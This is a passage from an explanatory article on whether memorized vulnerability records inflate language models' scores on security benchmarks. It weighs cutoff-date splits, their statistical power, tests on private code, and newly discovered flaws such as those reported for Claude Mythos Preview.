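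The benchmark's split by date has the same weakness. The eight original models that Zibaeirad and Vieira tested averaged 44.3% on CVEs up to 2024 and 44.7% on those from 2025. Models that had not memorized the older CVEs would be expected to score about the same on both sets, but so would models that were mostly guessing. Among the tuned variants, only the DeepSeek-R1 group dropped clearly, from 40.3% to 32.9%, largely because two of its five variants declined to answer far more often on the newer set.

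Larger models have a similar problem with pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 models on 1,000 vulnerable-patched pairs. Sixty-four of the models gave both functions in a pair the same answer more often than they would have if the two answers were independent. GPT-5.2 flagged both functions as vulnerable in 82% of the pairs and got both right in 11%.

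They also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six open models, which are the values a model computes while it reads the code. The classifier ranked the vulnerable function above the patched one in 78% of pairs whose functions had similar lengths, although the models' written answers were at or only slightly above chance. A model's activations can therefore contain useful information about a pair that its answer doesn't reflect. The same could be true of a memorized patch, so a score near chance is poor evidence that a model has memorized nothing.

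### How many copies it takes

Two experiments from outside security give a better idea of how the gain depends on repetition. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted answers to MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, in pretraining data. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch, each on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems and their solutions.

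Models trained on up to ten copies of the problems and their solutions solved hardly more problems than models trained on clean text. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell to almost zero at every level of contamination they tested. The models had therefore memorized the text of the solutions without learning how to solve the problems.

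Yet even one copy clearly lowered the loss on the correct solutions. In almost all models, the loss fell below the level the team extrapolated for unlimited training on clean text. So between one and ten copies, the models had stored something about the answers but could not yet write them out. A membership test might detect this exposure even though it inflates the score very little.

The form of the answer also affects how much memorization helps. A model has to reproduce a long solution without deviating from it, which gets harder with every token. When Schaeffer and colleagues sampled answers at random according to the model's probabilities, heavily contaminated models solved up to 40 times fewer problems than when they always took the most probable token. For models trained on ten or fewer copies, the score only halved.

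*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested much shorter answers. Each task shows a database query or a small Python function with one missing value, four candidates for that value, and a meaningless key. A private list assigns the correct value to each key, and nothing in the task reveals it. A model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, so it should get about 25% of the tasks right.

For each model and language, Singh trained two LoRA adapters (sets of additional weights), each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. This allows a comparison on every task between an adapter trained on its answer and one that wasn't. Both adapters learned the same format from equally large training sets, so neither general practice nor task difficulty can explain a difference between their results on the same task. The *RustMizan* experiment has no such control.

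| Model and language | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming fields or tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 | +10.3 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 | +4.1 | +4.5 |

These gains are small for adapters trained on each answer 64 times, 32 times in each of two formats. Singh ran the adapters at reduced strength, which probably lowered the gains, so their size is weak evidence about contamination elsewhere. Singh didn't vary the number of repetitions, so the experiment can't show how the gain grows with repetition. It also showed no consistent effect of model size, since the larger model gained more on SQL and less on Python.

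Rewording eliminated the gain on MATH but hardly changed it here, probably because the key stays the same in every version and the answer is a single choice. Neither experiment measures security skills, but vulnerability detection and repair differ in a similar way. In detection, the answer can be one word, and a library or function name can act as the key. In repair, the model has to write code, much like writing a whole solution in MATH. Rewording should therefore reduce the benefit of memorized labels less than that of memorized patches, and the detection scores of the two Qwen copies in *RustMizan* are consistent with this.

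### Late fine-tuning and early exposure

Fine-tuning on a benchmark exposes a model to the answers more than reading a few CVE pages during pretraining does. The fine-tuned model copies in *RustMizan* were trained on every item at least ten times, with the answer in exactly the format the test requires. A patch in a public repository isn't labeled with an answer in that format, and pretraining may include it only once or twice.

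A security patch also makes up a far smaller share of a large model's training data than the planted test sets did in these experiments. For the largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained, 100 copies of the MATH test set made up about 2% of the training tokens, and a single copy about 0.02%. In a training set as large as Llama 3.1's, one copy would make up about 0.00001%, and a single patch thousands of times less.

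Later training can also weaken what a model has memorized. When Schaeffer and colleagues continued pretraining on fresh text, the advantage of contaminated models shrank. For models with 93 million parameters, this dilution outweighed the benefit of the additional text even with one copy of the test set. Fine-tuning heavily contaminated models on MATH's separate training problems raised their loss on the test problems, because the models forgot solutions they had memorized. Commercial models undergo much more training after they are first trained on a web page, whereas *RustMizan* and *LeakScale* tested models directly after exposure.

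The gains from late fine-tuning therefore probably overstate what a model gains from a few scattered exposures to an obscure flaw. They may be more accurate for a famous flaw with hundreds of public copies. The leading models are thousands of times larger than those in the MATH experiment, and if the effect of size holds at that scale, they may need far fewer copies.

Late exposure also sometimes happens in practice, because developers train models on CTF writeups and on material derived from CVE entries, as Ovadia and colleagues did. If such data contains the test items, *RustMizan* gives a fairly realistic picture of the result. The missing experiment for pretraining is to plant invented vulnerability records in a large training corpus, in known numbers of copies, and then test whether the trained model can find the flaws.

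## Comparing scores before and after a model's training cutoff

Outsiders can use dates to check a commercial model for memorization, since they cannot plant vulnerability records in its training data. Training data that ends in June 2024 may describe a flaw made public in 2022, but probably not one made public in 2025. The most common check for contamination compares the model's success rates on benchmark flaws disclosed before and after its training cutoff. If the model does clearly worse on the newer flaws, memorization may have raised its score on the older ones.

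Some studies test models only on flaws disclosed after their training cutoff. *AXE* (2026), for example, presents a system that tries to confirm reported flaws in web applications by exploiting them. Its experiments run GPT-4o on flaws disclosed from 1 May 2024 onwards, after the model's documented cutoff of 1 October 2023. The model is therefore less likely to have remembered them, but a test with only newer flaws can't show how much memory adds to a score on older ones.

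### CyberGym's two groups

The best-known comparison is in *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, disclosed between 1 January 2017 and 21 April 2025. All of them come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds crashes by running programs on huge numbers of random inputs.

In the main task, an agent receives the project's code from before the patch and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, and must write a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. The testers compile the program with sanitizers, extra checks that stop it when it misuses memory. An attempt succeeds if the input crashes the old version but not the patched one. The median codebase has about 387,000 lines, and the median patch changes seven lines.

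GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions by rephrasing the developers' notes on each patch. A model may have seen the original note and patch in training. Remembering them would help it locate the flaw, but it would still have to build the input.

Wang and colleagues compared the two sides of the cutoff for four models with more than 50 newer flaws each:

| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | p-value (Fisher's exact test) |
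|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true success rates were the same before and after the cutoff. None of these gaps is statistically significant by the usual standard of p below 0.05, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has a limited impact on the benchmark.

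### How large a gap the test could find

GPT-4.1 is the only one of the four models with a drop, from 9.7% to 5.6%. Wang and colleagues also applied a two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap by its standard error (the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce). If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of flaws, and $\hat{p}$ the success rate of both groups together, then

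$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

GPT-4.1 reproduced 141 of all 1,507 flaws, so $\hat{p}$ is 0.0936. The standard error is 0.0257, the gap is 0.0411, and z is about 1.6, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.11, so the gap is not statistically significant. If GPT-4.1 had reproduced six of the 142 newer flaws instead of eight, z would have been about 2.2 and the p-value about 0.03, and the gap would have been significant.

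A null result is reassuring only if the test would probably have found a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). GPT-4.1's standard error was 0.0257, so its success rate would have had to fall by roughly 7 percentage points, from 9.7% to below 3%. If contamination had doubled its score on the older flaws, and its true rate on the newer ones was 4.9%, the test would have missed the difference about half the time.

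The other three comparisons are weaker still. By the same rough calculation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had to lose about 10 of its 11.9 points for the drop to be significant, and GPT-5 about 7 of its 7.7. The test could hardly have detected a drop for o4-mini, because the p-value would have been about 0.06 even if the model had failed on all 142 newer flaws.

Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues write that they see "no strong effect" of contamination, which describes the evidence better than "limited impact". The data rule out memorization as the source of nearly all of GPT-4.1's score. They are compatible with a true gap of about 7 points, and also with a slightly higher success rate on the newer flaws.

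Wang and colleagues also argue that the low success rates are evidence against memorization. The rates do show that the models hadn't memorized working answers to most tasks, but they don't show how many of the successes depended on memory. Low rates also limit how much score inflation a cutoff split can find, because the inflation can't be larger than the score. At most, o4-mini could have gained 2.4 points from memory.

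In a harder version of the task, the agent gets only the code and no description of the flaw, so remembering the flaw should help more. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws overall and the same share of the newer ones (5 of 142). Its success rate did not drop on newer flaws as it did in the main task, but five successes are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the two groups were equally difficult by comparing the lengths of the known crashing inputs, because agents succeed less often when the input has to be long. The lengths were similar, but the groups differ in origin. Of the 1,507 flaws, 1,368 come from an existing collection that ends in July 2024, and Wang and colleagues gathered the other 139 themselves. Those 139 make up nearly all of the 142 flaws that are newer than the training cutoffs of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, so the cutoff almost coincides with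 a change in how the benchmark was assembled.

### CyberGym scores since then

Scores have risen sharply since that analysis. In the original paper, Claude Sonnet 4 led the main comparison with 17.9%, and GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a subset of 300 flaws when it had more room to reason. A web summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *CyberGym*, lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst, several companies now claim more than 90%. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has dropped CyberGym from its system card, the document it publishes with a new model, because the benchmark is saturated.

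Memorization can inflate a high score far more than a low one, but nobody can repeat the split on the newest models, because CyberGym's most recent flaw dates from April 2025, before their cutoffs. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical research tasks, lists developers' published cutoffs for eight current models. The earliest is September 2025, and the others include 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 67% on CyberGym, has a cutoff of May 2025, so its training data could also cover every flaw in the benchmark.

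The split therefore can't show how much of the rise from about 20% to over 90% comes from memorization. The split showed no strong effect in models that failed at least 88% of the tasks, which is weak evidence about models that solve nearly all of them. Much larger models may also memorize more, as the experiments with planted mathematics problems suggest.

depthfirst found that some of the remaining failures were due to faults in the benchmark, such as a description that doesn't match the patch or the expected crash. An agent that works from the description alone should fail on such an item. If it reproduces the expected crash anyway, it may have remembered the flaw or found it by luck.

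### Splits at higher success rates

The smallest gap a test can reliably detect also depends on the model's success rate. If a model solved half of CyberGym, with the same numbers of older and newer flaws as for GPT-4.1, that gap would be about 12 points, or a quarter of the model's score. For GPT-4.1 it is 7 points, or nearly three quarters of its score. Detecting a 5-point gap when a model solves half the benchmark would take more than 1,800 newer flaws, more than the whole benchmark contains.

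*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested an agent at roughly this level. The agent receives the patch for a Linux kernel flaw and has to write a program that triggers the flaw. The 100 flaws come from kernelCTF, a Google program whose participants often publish their exploits with explanations, so a model could have memorized a complete solution. The split uses a cutoff of 30 September 2024 and the date on which developers submitted each patch:

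| Setting | 58 flaws before the cutoff | 42 flaws after the cutoff | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 48.3% | 45.2% | 0.84 |
| XHigh | 58.6% | 52.4% | 0.55 |

Before comparing success rates, the researchers checked that both groups contained similar shares of the flaws that agents find hardest. Race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of two operations, made up 24% of each group. The main types of memory error were also about equally common in both.

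With only 100 flaws, though, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 28 points or more. The observed gaps of 3 and 6 points could be chance. In a repeat of the XHigh run under identical conditions, the overall success rate fell from 56% to 52%, a change of similar size that is unrelated to dates. The results count against the idea that the agent mostly repeats published exploits, but they can't rule out that memorization inflated the score by 10 points.

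The agent wrote a working program on its first attempt for six flaws in the XHigh setting and ten in the Medium setting. These are the cases where one would most suspect memorization. In each setting, three of these flaws came from after the cutoff, so the agent can succeed immediately without having seen the exploit. If most of these successes had relied on remembered exploits, the flaws should have been heavily concentrated before the cutoff.

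Kim and colleagues ran a cutoff analysis on 2026 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Their agents search compiled parts of the Windows kernel for flaws, without source code or hints about where to look. To check for exposure, the researchers compared successive Windows updates and dated the fixes for 228 known flaws. They could then check whether the fix for each flaw an agent found was public before the model's cutoff.

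At most 27 of the 248 findings (11%) could reflect exposure to a public update. This count is more informative than a comparison of averages because it puts an upper limit on the number of findings that memory of an update could explain. The limit depends on how completely the researchers identified earlier fixes, and it doesn't cover flaws that someone described publicly before Microsoft fixed them.

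### When the two groups differ in more than date

A split by date measures contamination only if the groups are otherwise alike. This condition is the main problem for the comparison in *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built 12 vulnerable web systems and divided an attack on them into stages, such as listing possible weaknesses, deciding which to try first and writing the exploit. Nine models attempted 346 tasks, for which experts had supplied the correct answers.

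The systems contain 291 vulnerabilities, of which 208 have a public CVE entry and 83 do not. Yang and colleagues compared tasks on vulnerabilities disclosed before each model's cutoff with all other tasks. The second group therefore mixes newer CVEs with weaknesses that have no CVE entry, such as weak passwords. Only 13 of the 96 vulnerabilities in this group are newer CVEs for Claude 3.7, and only 11 of 94 are for Qwen-Plus.

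Yang and colleagues conclude that older flaws give no consistent advantage across the stages. Within single stages, however, the results are strikingly consistent. A positive gap in this table means that models scored higher on the flaws from before their cutoff, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Stage | Range of gaps | Models that scored higher on older flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Listing weaknesses | +0.10 to +0.30 | 9 of 9 |
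| Filtering out those that don't apply | −0.23 to +0.32 | 7 of 9 |
| Deciding what to attack first | −0.09 to +0.30 | 7 of 9 |
| Writing an exploit that works | −0.75 to −0.29 | 0 of 9 |
| Repairing a broken exploit | −0.48 to +0.06 | 1 of 9 |

Every model did better on the older flaws when listing weaknesses, but this advantage may have come from web searches during the test rather than from memory. For this task, the models wrote search queries that software ran on the web. CVE entries follow a standard format and are easy to find, while information on other weaknesses is scattered across forums and blogs. On average, the models identified only 17% of the weaknesses without a CVE number.

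The opposite result for exploits is just as hard to interpret. It probably arises because many of the weaknesses without a CVE number take less code to exploit, not because having read about a flaw makes a model so much worse at exploiting it. Logging in with a weak password, for example, is simpler than sending a long and precisely formatted request. Yang and colleagues also gave the models the relevant details of each vulnerability at this stage, so remembering them would help less. Comparing only vulnerabilities with CVE numbers would be cleaner, but it would leave too few newer ones for most of the models.

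For this reason, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) declined to calculate an overall rate in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*. Their benchmark, KEX-bench, has 45 tasks based on 40 Linux and Windows CVEs. In each task, the agent has to use the flaw to achieve a specific effect, such as writing a given value to a given address in kernel memory, rather than just crash the system. Addresses and values change with every run, so an agent can't succeed by replaying an old exploit unchanged, although remembering how it worked would still help.

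Jang and colleagues compared the publication dates of all 40 CVEs with the models' documented cutoffs and found only three that were newer than any model's cutoff. Across the combinations of agent and model, these three CVEs gave 16 post-cutoff test results per setting. Thirteen of the 16 are on Windows, where the tasks are much harder, and ten of those 13 concern the same flaw, CVE-2025-60719.

Their results show that a combined rate for Windows and Linux would be misleading. Without an example exploit to start from, the agents solved 3 of 220 Windows attempts (1.4%) and 34 of 275 Linux attempts (12.4%). If the age of a flaw made no difference, 13 Windows and 3 Linux attempts on newer flaws would together produce about 0.55 successes, or 3.4%, compared with 7.5% for all attempts. The success rate would seem to fall by more than half on newer flaws, even if no model had memorized anything.

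The usual advice to test on flaws from after the cutoff is hard to follow for specialized tasks. Setting up one kernel flaw so that software can check an exploit takes a lot of manual work, and each new model leaves fewer flaws newer than its training data.

### What a disclosure date misses

A disclosure date is only a rough guide to what a model has seen, partly because vulnerable code can be years older than its CVE entry. The previously unknown flaws that Wang and colleagues' agents found had existed for at least 969 days on average. A model may therefore have trained on the code containing a flaw disclosed after its cutoff, along with the project's documentation and bug reports. If that familiarity helps, it helps with flaws disclosed both before and after the cutoff, so comparing scores on the two groups can only measure the advantage of having seen the fix or an explanation of the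 flaw.

The fix may also be public before the disclosure. Zip Slip's CVE entry, for example, came three months after the patch. If a model's training data ended between the two dates, a split by CVE date would count the flaw as unseen. Using the date of the patch, as *Patch-to-PoC* does, avoids this mistake. *BioStudyBench* goes further and dates its biomedical papers by their earliest public version of any kind, so it excluded 95 that had appeared earlier as preprints.

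Cutoffs are often vague. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a study of coding agents, asked a DeepSeek model for its cutoff several times and got three different answers, ranging from July 2023 to July 2024. The study therefore uses a fixed list of cutoffs and accepts only problems that are at least 30 days newer than the latest of them. Some developers give no date, so *Reconstruction* (2026), which tests whether models can recover research ideas, had to infer a cutoff for Kimi K3. Others name only a month, and Jang and colleagues left out any CVE published in that month.

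A published cutoff may also describe only the main body of training data. After pretraining, developers train models further on conversations, programming tasks and other material, some of which may be newer. *Harness or Model?* acknowledges that a list of cutoffs can't rule out exposure through this later training. The release date is a firmer limit, since weights can't contain anything from after the day they were published. It works well for open models, but when a model is behind an API, testers also have to make sure that the company hasn't replaced it with a newer version under the same name.

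Most of these problems shrink the measured gap, because they put flaws that the model has learned about into the group that counts as unseen. In the leakage experiment by Evertz and colleagues, the overall gain was roughly the share of leaked items times the gain on each of them. The same reasoning gives the expected gap for a cutoff split:

$$\text{gap} \approx (q_{\text{before}} - q_{\text{after}}) \cdot g$$

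Here $q_{\text{before}}$ and $q_{\text{after}}$ are the shares of older and newer flaws about which the model has memorized something useful, and $g$ is the average gain on such a flaw. Suppose a model has memorized something useful about 40% of the older flaws and 10% of the newer ones, and that this raises its chance of success on each of those flaws by 20 percentage points. Memorization then adds 8 points to its score on the older flaws and 2 points to its score on the newer ones, so the gap between the scores is only 6 points. With numbers like those in CyberGym, that gap would usually go undetected too.

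Differences in difficulty can distort the gap in either direction. OSS-Fuzz has been running since 2016, and in many projects the flaws that are easiest to trigger probably turned up first. Newer flaws could then be harder for everyone, and the lower scores on them would look like contamination. If the newer flaws were easier, they would hide contamination. The formula doesn't account for difficulty. Similar input lengths or similar shares of race conditions among older and newer flaws reduce this concern but don't remove it.

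A model whose training data could include all the flaws, such as Claude Opus 4.6, whose cutoff is later than the newest flaw in CyberGym, can serve as a control. If Opus 4.6 also did worse on flaws from after mid-2024, those flaws are probably harder, which would be enough to explain GPT-4.1's drop of 4 points. If it did equally well on flaws from before and after mid-2024, memorization would be a more plausible explanation. This comparison would only require breaking down existing results by date. However, a model that solves nearly every task would be a poor control because its scores couldn't reveal small differences in difficulty.

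Researchers could also plot success against disclosure date instead of forming two groups. Difficulty should change gradually over the years, while reduced exposure should lower success mainly near the cutoff. The drop might not be sharp, because explanations and copies of a patch accumulate for months after disclosure. A model has therefore had less chance to memorize flaws disclosed shortly before its cutoff than older ones.

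## Testing on private code and newly discovered vulnerabilities

Testers can choose flaws with no published answer instead of relying on disclosure dates. They can take these flaws from private code, which the model should never have seen, or look for unreported flaws in public code.

### Teamscale's 35 private flaws

Dozono and colleagues presented the main comparison on private code at the software engineering conference ASE in November 2025. Their private cases are 35 flaws in Teamscale, a commercial code-quality tool with more than 1.7 million lines of Java and TypeScript. The flaws have no CVE entries, but security experts confirmed each one. Two of the five researchers work for Teamscale's maker, CQSE, which records security bugs and their fixes in internal tickets. The public cases are 100 of the 120 in CWE-Bench-Java. The researchers dropped the other 20 for technical reasons, such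 as files too long for the models.

Each of five models received the files that the developers later changed and had to name the methods to fix. All five did worse on the private code:

| Model | F1, public code | F1, private code | Drop | Statistically significant drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.28 | 29 points | Precision, recall, F1 |
| o3-mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 25 points | Precision, recall, F1 |
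| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.51 | 20 points | Precision, recall |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.32 | 19 points | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.35 | 15 points | Precision, F1 |

(The drops come from unrounded scores.)

Average precision fell from 56% to 34%, and average recall from 67% to 45%. The last column is based on the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether scores in one group tend to be higher than in the other. Gemini's drop is about as large as GPT-4o's, but it could be due to chance. With 35 private cases, a single case changes recall by almost 3 points.

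The lower precision means the models also raised more false alarms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made about 0.9 wrong reports per public case and 1.4 per private case, and GPT-4o about 0.4 and 0.7. Memorization could explain this if a model that remembers the answer reports little else. But longer or more complicated files would have the same effect, because they contain more code that looks suspicious. Some of the "wrong" reports may describe real flaws that CQSE hasn't found.

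### Access control, injection and the split by date

The private flaws have no CWE labels, so Dozono and colleagues sorted all cases into two broad classes. Access control has 46 public and 25 private cases. Injection, where an attacker's input is executed as code or commands, has 54 public and 10 private cases. From public to private cases, the average F1 score fell by 27 points for access control and by about 16 for injection. GPT-4o's score dropped from 0.80 to 0.45 on access control but rose slightly on injection, from 0.63 to 0.67. The injection results are very uncertain because they depend on only ten private cases. GPT-4o found seven of these and Gemini found one.

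The larger share of access control flaws in the private set can't explain the overall drop. In public code, the models found access control flaws slightly more often than injection flaws. If they had found each class as often in private code as in public code, their average recall would have risen from 67% to about 69%, but it fell to 45%.

However, a more important difference may be the kinds of flaws within each class. All 46 public access control cases are path traversals, like Zip Slip, because the researchers put no other CWE category from the public set in this class. Path traversals follow a familiar pattern. Access control flaws can also include missing permission checks, which are harder to recognize because a model has to know which users should be allowed to do what. If the private set contains many missing permission checks, part of the 27-point drop comes from this difference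 in the type of flaw.

Dozono and colleagues also split the public cases by date, into 81 with CVE entries from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 onwards. F1 scores were 5 to 26 points lower on the newer cases. Only three of the 15 comparisons (three measures for each of five models) were statistically significant: recall and F1 for o3-mini, and recall for GPT-4o. The researchers call the result inconclusive.

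The date dividing older cases from newer ones is also too early to separate flaws the models had seen from those they hadn't. GPT-4o and o3-mini have a training cutoff of October 2023, Gemini 1.5 Pro of November 2023, and the two Claude models of April and October 2024. All but one of the 19 newer CVE entries date from 2023, so the Claude models could have trained on at least 18 of them, and the other three models on any that predate their own cutoffs. The average F1 score was still 13 points lower on the newer cases, perhaps because the models had seen fewer copies of these records or because the cases were harder.

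### What else could explain the drop

Dozono and colleagues see their results as strong evidence that contamination inflates scores. Their statistical tests support a narrower conclusion, which is that most of the models did worse on these 35 cases than on the 100 public ones. The cause could be any combination of three things:

$$\text{drop} = R + F + D$$

Here $R$ is the benefit of remembering particular flaws, and it is the only term that counts as score inflation. $F$ is the benefit of knowing the public projects in general, and $D$ is the effect of any difference in difficulty.

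Familiarity with the code could matter a lot. A model's training data may include documentation, tutorials and Stack Overflow questions about a popular library's classes. This helps the model infer what a method is supposed to do, even if the training data doesn't describe the flaw. The training data has no such material on Teamscale's internal classes, and the files that define them may be missing from the prompt, which contains only the files that the fix changed.

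Difficulty is hard to rule out because all the private flaws come from one product. The public cases come from 100 projects, so one unusual project has little effect on the average. If Teamscale's architecture is hard for models to follow, all 35 private cases are affected. Dozono and colleagues acknowledge that the product could be an outlier and describe their work as a case study. One way to estimate $D$ would be to run a conventional rule-based scanner on both sets. Such a scanner does not learn from training data, so a similar drop in its performance would suggest that the private flaws are harder to find.

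The distinction between memory and familiarity matters less to a company that wants to use a model on its own code. The model will have neither advantage there, so a public benchmark may overstate its performance even if $R$ is zero.

There is little other evidence from closed-source code. Dozono and colleagues cite *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-Source Data* (2024), which compared how well models complete and summarize open- and closed-source code, tasks that don't involve finding vulnerabilities. It found no significant difference for C# but a significant decline on closed-source C++. Private code is therefore not always harder for models, and results from a single system or language don't reliably predict results for others.

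Private test sets are also difficult to share. Dozono and colleagues have not published theirs, because publication would let it enter future training data, but they offer it to individual research groups. To test the models, they had to send the code to the AI companies under contracts between those companies and CQSE. Whether a private test set stays unseen after its first use depends on such agreements.

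### Unreported flaws in public projects

A newly discovered flaw in a public project removes the published answer but leaves the model's familiarity with the code:

| Test material | Is the code in the training data? | Is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Published CVE | Probably | Probably, if older than the cutoff |
| New flaw in a public project | Probably | No |
| Flaw in private code | No | No |

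In principle, testers could estimate $R$ by comparing published CVEs with new flaws, and $F$ by comparing new flaws with flaws in private code. But the three groups would have to be equally difficult, and new flaws are probably harder to find because, by definition, everyone else has missed them.

Korda and Evron tested OpenAnt, their vulnerability scanner, on new flaws because high scores on public benchmarks may come from memorization. They also suggest that the code they scanned may not be in the models' training data. This is unlikely, since the eight projects include OpenSSL and WordPress and each has more than 10,000 stars on GitHub. Their main argument doesn't depend on this, though, because a discovery counts against pure recall as long as the answer is missing from the training data, even if the code is there.

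Wang and colleagues found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities by accident, while agents were trying to reproduce known ones for CyberGym. Of the agents' inputs, 759 also crashed the patched version of the program, and 35 of those still crashed the latest version. The researchers traced these 35 crashes to the nine vulnerabilities. They then had agents search 431 open-source projects without any description of a flaw. GPT-4.1 found seven new vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22, including four that GPT-4.1 also found. The search therefore added 25, for a total of 34.

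The accidental crashes also revealed 18 patches that had fixed only part of the original flaw. These are weaker evidence against recall, because the agents had been given a description of the original flaw and the remaining problem had the same cause.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for testing the model on unknown flaws. The model had nearly reached the maximum on most existing benchmarks, and with known flaws it is hard to tell new abilities from cases where the model "simply remembered the solution". The researchers had seen signs of such recall when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux kernel flaws. In a few cases, including CVE-2024-1086, it referred to published exploit walkthroughs.

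For the new tests, Carlini and colleagues put each project in a container with no internet access, so the model could not search the web. They asked the model to find a vulnerability and started each copy of it on a different file. The model could run the program to test suspected vulnerabilities, and another copy reviewed the reports. They say that this produced thousands of vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Human experts reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

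By April 2026, the developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic could describe only a few. For some of the others, it published a cryptographic hash of the report, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the text but changes if anyone alters the text. When Anthropic later releases the report, outsiders can use the hash to check that the report existed before the flaw became public. This is useful for testing because a model that finds a flaw after it is published may be recalling it.

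Carlini and colleagues describe in detail one flaw that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. It concerns how a computer confirms which parts of a data stream it has received. The code checked the end of each confirmed range but not the start. A start far outside the valid range made a calculation overflow, so that two conditions that should exclude each other were both true. The system then tried to write to an invalid address and crashed. To find the flaw, the model had to combine the missing check with the overflow and a rare path through the code, which would be difficult by copying a single published record.

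Carlini and colleagues write that they can be certain that a newly found flaw did not appear in the training data. This is true of the report on the flaw, unless someone had already described the problem publicly, for example in a forgotten bug report. The training data may still have contained something similar, and they attribute the success of language models partly to their "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs".

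### A new flaw with an old counterpart

One of Claude's discoveries closely resembles a flaw published almost two decades earlier. The FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026) credits CVE-2026-4747 to Nicholas Carlini using Claude. The flaw is in code that checks signatures on requests to a server. MIT (2007) had published an advisory about the same mistake in Kerberos, its widely used authentication software:

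| | MIT Kerberos | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|
| Function | `svcauth_gss_validate` | `svc_rpc_gss_validate` |
| Memory buffer | `rpchdr`, 128 bytes | `rpchdr`, 128 bytes |
| Longest input accepted | 400 bytes | 400 bytes |
| Mistake | Copies the input without checking that it fits | Copies the input without checking that it fits |
| Advisory | September 2007 | March 2026 |

The names suggest that the two pieces of code share an origin. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* traces the flawed FreeBSD code to November 2008, fourteen months after MIT published its patch. MIT's advisory names the function, the buffer and both sizes, and prints the corrected code. A model that remembered this text would only have needed to notice that FreeBSD's version lacked the same check.

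There is no direct evidence that Claude did this. Copying a long input into a short buffer is one of the best-known mistakes in C, and a careful reader could find it without having seen the Kerberos flaw. The fix proposed to FreeBSD also differs from MIT's, because it enlarges the buffer instead of rejecting inputs that don't fit. But this difference is weak evidence about the model, since Carlini says he wrote the email to FreeBSD himself.

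Researchers could run a perturbation test by renaming the function and the buffer in the unpatched FreeBSD code and giving both versions to a model whose training ended before March 2026. If the model found the flaw much less often after the renaming, the familiar names had probably helped. Researchers could also sort a large set of new flaws by their similarity to the closest published flaw. A model that relies on remembered examples should do much better on flaws with a close counterpart, if the others are equally hard to find.

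Recognizing an old mistake in new code is a skill that human researchers use too. It doesn't inflate the score, because no published text described this flaw in FreeBSD. But a model that is good at it may be much worse at finding flaws unlike any in its training data. A flaw's discovery date alone doesn't show which of the two abilities the model used.

### What a count of new flaws can't measure

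A model that discovers new vulnerabilities can do more than repeat published answers. But these discoveries don't show how much memorization inflates its benchmark scores, because a skilled model can still get extra points from memory.

Measuring how much memorization inflates a model's score requires comparing its success rate on old flaws with its rate on new ones. The rate on new flaws can't be calculated because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a project contains. Suppose a model solves 80% of a benchmark and also finds 50 new flaws in other projects. If those projects contained 60 new flaws in total, it found 83% of them, but if they contained 500, it found only 10%.

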